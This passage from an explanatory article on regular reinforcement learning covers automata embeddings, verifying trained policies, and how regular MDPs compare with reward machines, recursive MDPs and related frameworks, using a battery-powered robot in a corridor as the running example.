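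The following year, Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitably trained encoder gives two automata the same vector exactly when they represent the same task. This rules out both errors described above. The proof assumes that the encoder has enough capacity and that training reaches the optimum, which PPO doesn't guarantee. In practice, they minimise the automata and use as many rounds of message passing as there are nodes, instead of a fixed three. After training on automata with at most 10 nodes, they sampled others with up to 20 nodes and found no two different automata with the same vector.

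But minimal deterministic automata can be very large. *Tensorized Automata* (Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri, 2026; Dweep Trivedi, not Ashutosh Trivedi) uses alternating automata, which can be far smaller because their transitions can require several conditions at once. On unseen tasks that involve at least two events, its agent succeeded 77.3% of the time, and a "task-blind" agent, which received no information about the task, succeeded 62.3% of the time. When agents lost a point for breaking a task's rules, the first agent succeeded 75.5% of the time and the task-blind agent 24.0%.

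An agent that ignores its automaton can apparently do quite well under some rewards, so learning curves alone don't show how much the automaton contributes. Balakrishnan and colleagues also report that their method did worse in Letterworld than the 2024 encoder of Yalcinkaya and colleagues, reaching 70.2% against 87.2%. A task-blind agent reached 30.8%.

### Is the trained policy safe?

Rewarding safe behaviour doesn't prove that the resulting policy is safe. PPO trains a policy that samples each action from a probability distribution. If the policy picks the right action in token passing with probability 0.999 at every step, it has a 97% chance of making no mistakes in 30 steps but only a 37% chance in 1,000 steps.

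Always taking the most likely action after training removes this randomness. Each symbolic state in token passing covers every possible number of processes, so a single run of 30 correct steps by this deterministic policy proves that it is safe for 30 steps in a system of any size. With the two parity automata, checking that the network chooses a for even and b for odd is enough to prove the policy safe forever. Dohmen and colleagues don't report such a check. With the raw automata, the policy must eventually fail, by the argument about piecewise linear heads.

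Most problems don't reduce to two inputs. Dohmen calls verification a crucial part of deep reinforcement learning, because training isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy. One approach is to take a set of possible inputs and compute, layer by layer, a set that is sure to contain all the resulting outputs. If that set contains no unsafe output, the network is safe for all those inputs.

Such methods usually describe the sets with geometric shapes. An appendix to the thesis tests some new shapes on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but not on any of the four policies from regular reinforcement learning. Dohmen suggests using regular languages instead, since the tangrams show that automata can represent regions of space. Researchers could then apply techniques from regular model checking to neural networks, but the thesis leaves open what advantages regular languages would have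 over geometric shapes.

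## How does it differ from reward machines and recursive reinforcement learning?

Several other frameworks combine automata with reinforcement learning, but their automata describe different things. A battery example from *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows the differences. A robot has to reach a goal in a grid. Each step it waits at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each move uses one. The battery can hold unlimited charge but must never run empty.

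Suppose the grid is a corridor of four cells, `s`, `x`, `y` and `g`, with the station at `s` and the goal at `g`. The robot starts at `s` with one unit of charge and fails as soon as its charge reaches 0, even if it has just arrived at the goal. It therefore needs four units before it leaves the station, and the fastest solution is to wait three times and then move three times.

| Framework | What the automaton or stack describes | Process the agent learns in | Can it track unlimited charge? |
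|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | how rewards depend on the past | finite | no |
| Regular decision process | how rewards and transitions depend on the past | finite | no |
| Pushdown reward machine | how rewards depend on the past, with a stack as memory | possibly infinite | yes |
| Recursive MDP | which procedure calls are unfinished | possibly infinite | yes |
| Regular MDP | the current state | possibly infinite | yes |

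### Reward machines

The robot's position isn't enough to determine whether its battery has run out, so a reward for safe arrival has to depend on the history. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and others introduced in 2018, tracks the relevant part of that history. Each step in the environment has a label, here "wait" or "move". The machine follows the arrow with that label to its next node and outputs that arrow's reward.

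The agent then learns in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state is a pair of a cell and a node. This product is an ordinary Markov decision process, because the pair contains everything the next reward depends on. If the battery holds at most four units, the machine needs five nodes, for charges 0 to 4. The product has 4 × 5 = 20 states, and standard Q-learning works on it.

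If the battery can hold unlimited charge, no reward machine gets every reward right. Take a machine with n nodes and the n + 1 histories in which the robot waits 0, 1, …, n times. Two of these histories, with i and j waits (i < j), must lead to the same node. If the robot then makes i + 1 moves back and forth, its battery is empty in the first case but not in the second. The machine outputs the same rewards in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

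But an agent often doesn't need the exact reward function. In the corridor the goal is never more than three moves away, so a fifth unit of charge is useless. A machine that treats every charge above 4 as 4 would wrongly penalise a robot that stores ten units and then wanders for eight moves, but the best policy never does that. The five-node machine is therefore enough to learn an optimal policy. If moves sometimes failed at random, extra charge would always make success slightly more likely, and any cap could lead to a worse policy.

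Before regular reinforcement learning, Dohmen worked with Trivedi and others on probabilistic reward machines, which they presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2022. These machines move to their next node at random. In the example in Dohmen's thesis, an agent fetches coffee and delivers it to an office for a reward of 1, but one time in ten the coffee is weak and is rejected. The agent doesn't know the machine in advance, so an algorithm called RL* records how often each reward follows each history, builds a candidate machine from these counts, and has the agent look for runs that contradict it. In the coffee task, RL* estimated the chance of a reward on delivery at 0.91, close to the true 0.9.

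The product of a probabilistic reward machine and a finite environment is also finite. Dohmen argues that using a deterministic machine instead makes the model exponentially larger. The supporting theorem constructs a deterministic machine of exponential size but doesn't prove that every equivalent one must be that large.

### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, the transitions may depend on the history too. Suppose the battery holds four units, the robot has no charge gauge, and its moves fail half the time when fewer than three units remain. The robot's next cell then depends on how often it has waited and moved. A finite automaton can still track the charge, and combining it with the corridor gives the same 20 pairs as before.

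Dohmen and colleagues consider this line of work the closest to their own and name finiteness as the main difference. One can always convert a regular decision process into a larger but equivalent finite process, which isn't true of regular MDPs in general.

Another difference is that the environment provides the automaton in regular reinforcement learning, while in a regular decision process the automaton may be hidden, and the learner then has to infer it. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2024), for example, describes an algorithm that infers the automaton from records of earlier runs, without further exploration.

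### When the language is the state

In a regular MDP, a string can represent the robot's cell and charge directly. For example, `sccc` means that the robot is at the station with three units of charge. Waiting adds a `c`. To move the robot from `s` to `x`, a transducer replaces `s` with `x`, deletes one `c` and copies the rest, which gives `xcc`. The charge can grow without limit, so the orbit is infinite.

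The automata are useful mainly when the agent doesn't know the charge, so that each language contains more than one string. Suppose the robot starts at the station with at least one unit, which is the language `scc*`. Three waits give `sccccc*`, or at least four units. Three moves then lead through `xcccc*` and `yccc*` to `gcc*`, where at least one unit is left. This single run proves that the plan works for every possible initial charge. If the robot moved immediately, the next language would be `xc*`, which includes the empty battery `x`, and a reward function that checks for empty batteries would penalise that language.

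A reward machine has no counterpart to this, because it reads one history at a time. However, it can add memory to any environment whose steps have suitable labels, whereas a regular MDP needs the environment itself to be described as strings and transducers.

### Reward machines with a stack

One can also give the reward machine more memory. Hahn and colleagues suggested this for the battery in 2022, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack. For the battery, the machine pushes a symbol onto the stack when the robot waits and pops one when it moves. A single counter would also be enough, as in the counting reward automata that Bester and others proposed in 2024.

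The product now consists of triples of a cell, a node and a stack, so it may be infinite. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that see only the top k symbols of the stack. In the corridor, k = 4 is enough for an optimal policy, because the best action is the same for every charge of four or more. Their general test for whether a given k is enough compares the optimal values and actions of all stacks that agree in their top k symbols. If the product is infinite, one can run this test only after limiting the height of the stack.

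The size of the problem depends heavily on how many kinds of symbol the stack uses. Suppose the machine pushes at most one symbol per step in an episode of 100 steps. With one kind of symbol, as in the battery example, the stack has 101 possible contents. With two kinds, it has up to about 10³⁰.

### Recursive reinforcement learning

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi had already worked on infinite processes with Hahn, Schewe and Wojtczak. Their recursive Markov decision processes (MDPs) are sets of ordinary MDPs, called components, that can call one another or themselves, like procedures in a program. A component has entries, where a call begins, and exits, where it ends. When one component calls another, the system puts the call on a stack. When the called component reaches an exit, the system removes the call from the stack and continues at the point in the caller that matches that exit, so the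 exit works like a return value.

In the battery example, charging by one unit is a call and using one unit is a return, so the stack height equals the battery's charge. The component needs a separate exit for each cell the robot can move to, because the caller needs the robot's position.

Exact optimisation is impossible in general for recursive MDPs, as it is for regular MDPs. Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide for every recursive MDP whether some strategy has an expected total reward above a given threshold. This holds even if the expected number of steps before termination is finite under every strategy.

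They also prove PAC learnability, assuming that every strategy ends in finite expected time, even if the transition probabilities change slightly, and that the expected stack height keeps falling. The unmodified battery example violates these assumptions because the robot can wait at the station forever. Discounting solves this problem because a discount factor of λ has the same effect as ending the run with probability 1 − λ at every step.

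The proof relies on the fact that a recursive MDP has finitely many components, and so finitely many unknown probabilities, however high the stack grows. The learner estimates these probabilities and then evaluates the resulting model. In a regular MDP, the probabilities can differ for each language, so what the agent learns about one language may give it no information about the next.

### Replacing the stack by the values of its exits

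Hahn and colleagues also give a practical algorithm, Recursive Q-learning. When a component makes a call, the algorithm looks up the value of returning through each exit and stores these values in a vector v. The agent's choices during the call then depend on v instead of the whole stack. If the values are correct, this loses nothing, because the same behaviour is optimal for any two stacks with the same exit values.

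In the corridor, suppose each step costs 1 and failure costs much more. The value of an exit then depends on how many steps the robot still needs after moving to that cell. (The table lists all four cells, although the robot can only move to a neighbouring one.)

| Charge before the move | Steps left from `s` | Steps left from `x` | Steps left from `y` | Steps left from `g` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
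| 1 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 2 | 6 | fails | fails | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A robot at `x` with two units of charge has to turn back, because going on to `y` would leave it stranded, but with three units it should go on. The infinitely many possible charges produce only five different vectors, so a table with one entry for each combination of position, vector and action is finite.

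The agent doesn't know these values at first and has to learn them. When it takes action a at point q and returns through exit k with reward r, the algorithm updates its table as follows:

Q(q, v, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(q, v, a) + α · (r + v(k))

The vectors come from earlier entries in the table, so the same call can appear under many different vectors while those entries are still changing. Hahn and colleagues round the vectors to keep the table small. They also tested a version with a neural network that takes the vector as input.

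"Recursive Reinforcement Learning" proves convergence in two cases. In one, every component has a single exit, so the agent returns from a call to the same point whatever it does during the call. The rest of the stack therefore doesn't affect the best action, and the algorithm can ignore it. The battery robot doesn't fit this case because it can return in different cells.

The other case allows several exits but no randomness, and again requires every strategy to end. With finitely many actions and no randomness, infinitely many reachable situations would mean that some run never ends. So only finitely many situations are reachable from any given start, and the stack has a maximum height. For the battery, this limits the charge, so an ordinary reward machine is enough. The convergence proofs therefore cover unbounded stacks only for components with single exits.

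In practice, the algorithm also worked outside these cases. In one experiment, an agent had to choose between reliable and fast servers for a computing task that could be interrupted repeatedly. The problem involved both randomness and a component with two exits, yet Recursive Q-learning quickly reached the best policy, with an expected reward of −5.3425. Ordinary Q-learning, which treated calls and returns like any other transitions, kept oscillating around a worse policy. In another experiment, an agent had to reach the centre of a 3 × 3 grid with a sequence of moves that reads the same backwards. The neural version of Recursive Q-learning learned an optimal strategy, but a standard deep Q-network didn't find a good one.

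### A stack as a string

Dohmen and colleagues don't cite the work on recursive MDPs, and neither does Dohmen's thesis, so this comparison isn't theirs. A regular MDP can reproduce the dynamics of any recursive MDP. A string can hold the current point, followed by one letter for each unfinished call, starting with the most recent. A call inserts a letter near the front of the string and a return deletes one, and a transducer can do both while copying the rest. Another letter has to record the last reward, because rewards in a regular MDP depend only on the language.

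The string contains the same information as the stack, but the learner's input no longer identifies it as a stack. Recursive Q-learning relies on everything below the top of the stack staying fixed until the current call returns. Transducers can rewrite any part of a string, so a general learner for regular MDPs can't rely on this.

The equivalence classes that Dohmen and colleagues propose separate any two different battery charges, because enough pointless moves empty one battery before the other. This gives infinitely many classes, compared with five vectors of exit values. The exit values merge more charges because they depend on what happens under good play, not under every possible sequence of moves.

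However, regular MDPs can describe systems that a single stack can't. Suppose the robot also carries an unlimited amount of water, which it collects and uses independently of its charge. The string `xccc#ww` could represent three units of charge and two of water, and transducers could change either. A stack only gives access to its top, so it can't keep both counts. This added power means that the halting problem arises even without chance or choice, whereas an algorithm can decide whether a single-stack system without either ever halts.

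### Languages as goals

Trivedi and several co-authors also work on omega-regular objectives, where a language does describe what the agent should achieve. An omega-regular language is a set of infinite strings that a finite automaton can recognise. For an agent with a fixed-capacity battery, the goal could be "visit `g` infinitely often and never run out of charge". The language contains every infinite run that meets this goal, and the agent should maximise the probability that its own run is one of them. According to Dohmen, the usual method is to translate the language into a reward signal that guides the agent towards the goal.

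The positive results on regular MDPs depend on discounting, which doesn't suit such goals well. With λ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for only about 0.00004 of its full value, but a goal about visiting `g` forever concerns the distant future. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez, Somenzi and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for using discounted rewards and regularly resetting the environment, and they use average rewards instead.

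The two uses of languages could in principle be combined, with a regular MDP modeling the robot's environment and an omega-regular language specifying its goal. But the approximation and learning theorems for regular MDPs wouldn't apply, because their proofs rely on ignoring everything after a certain number of steps.

### Stronger transductions and later work

Dohmen's thesis proposes an extension of the framework called transition-regular MDPs. These would allow a more powerful class of string operations, confusingly called regular transductions, which can, for example, reverse a string in one step. The rational transductions in regular MDPs need many steps for this. Dohmen gives one that moves letters behind a marker one at a time, so that `abc` becomes `ab#c`, `a#cb`, `#cba` and finally `cba`. A string of length n takes n + 1 steps, so if the initial language is infinite, no finite number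 of steps reverses every string in it.

Repeated rational transductions can already simulate any computer, so the extension wouldn't make new computations possible. Dohmen hopes that it would make learning more efficient, because the agent could take bigger steps. But regular transductions can turn a regular language into one that isn't regular. For example, doubling every string of 0s and 1s yields the set of strings whose two halves are identical, which no finite automaton recognises. The graph neural network would then have no automaton to take as input. Dohmen leaves open whether there is another way to represent such states.

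There is little sign so far that other researchers have taken up regular reinforcement learning. The University of Colorado's catalogue gives an undated count of one citation for the paper by Dohmen and colleagues. Three of the paper's four authors also contributed to the 2025 work on average rewards, but that work concerns languages as goals, not as states.
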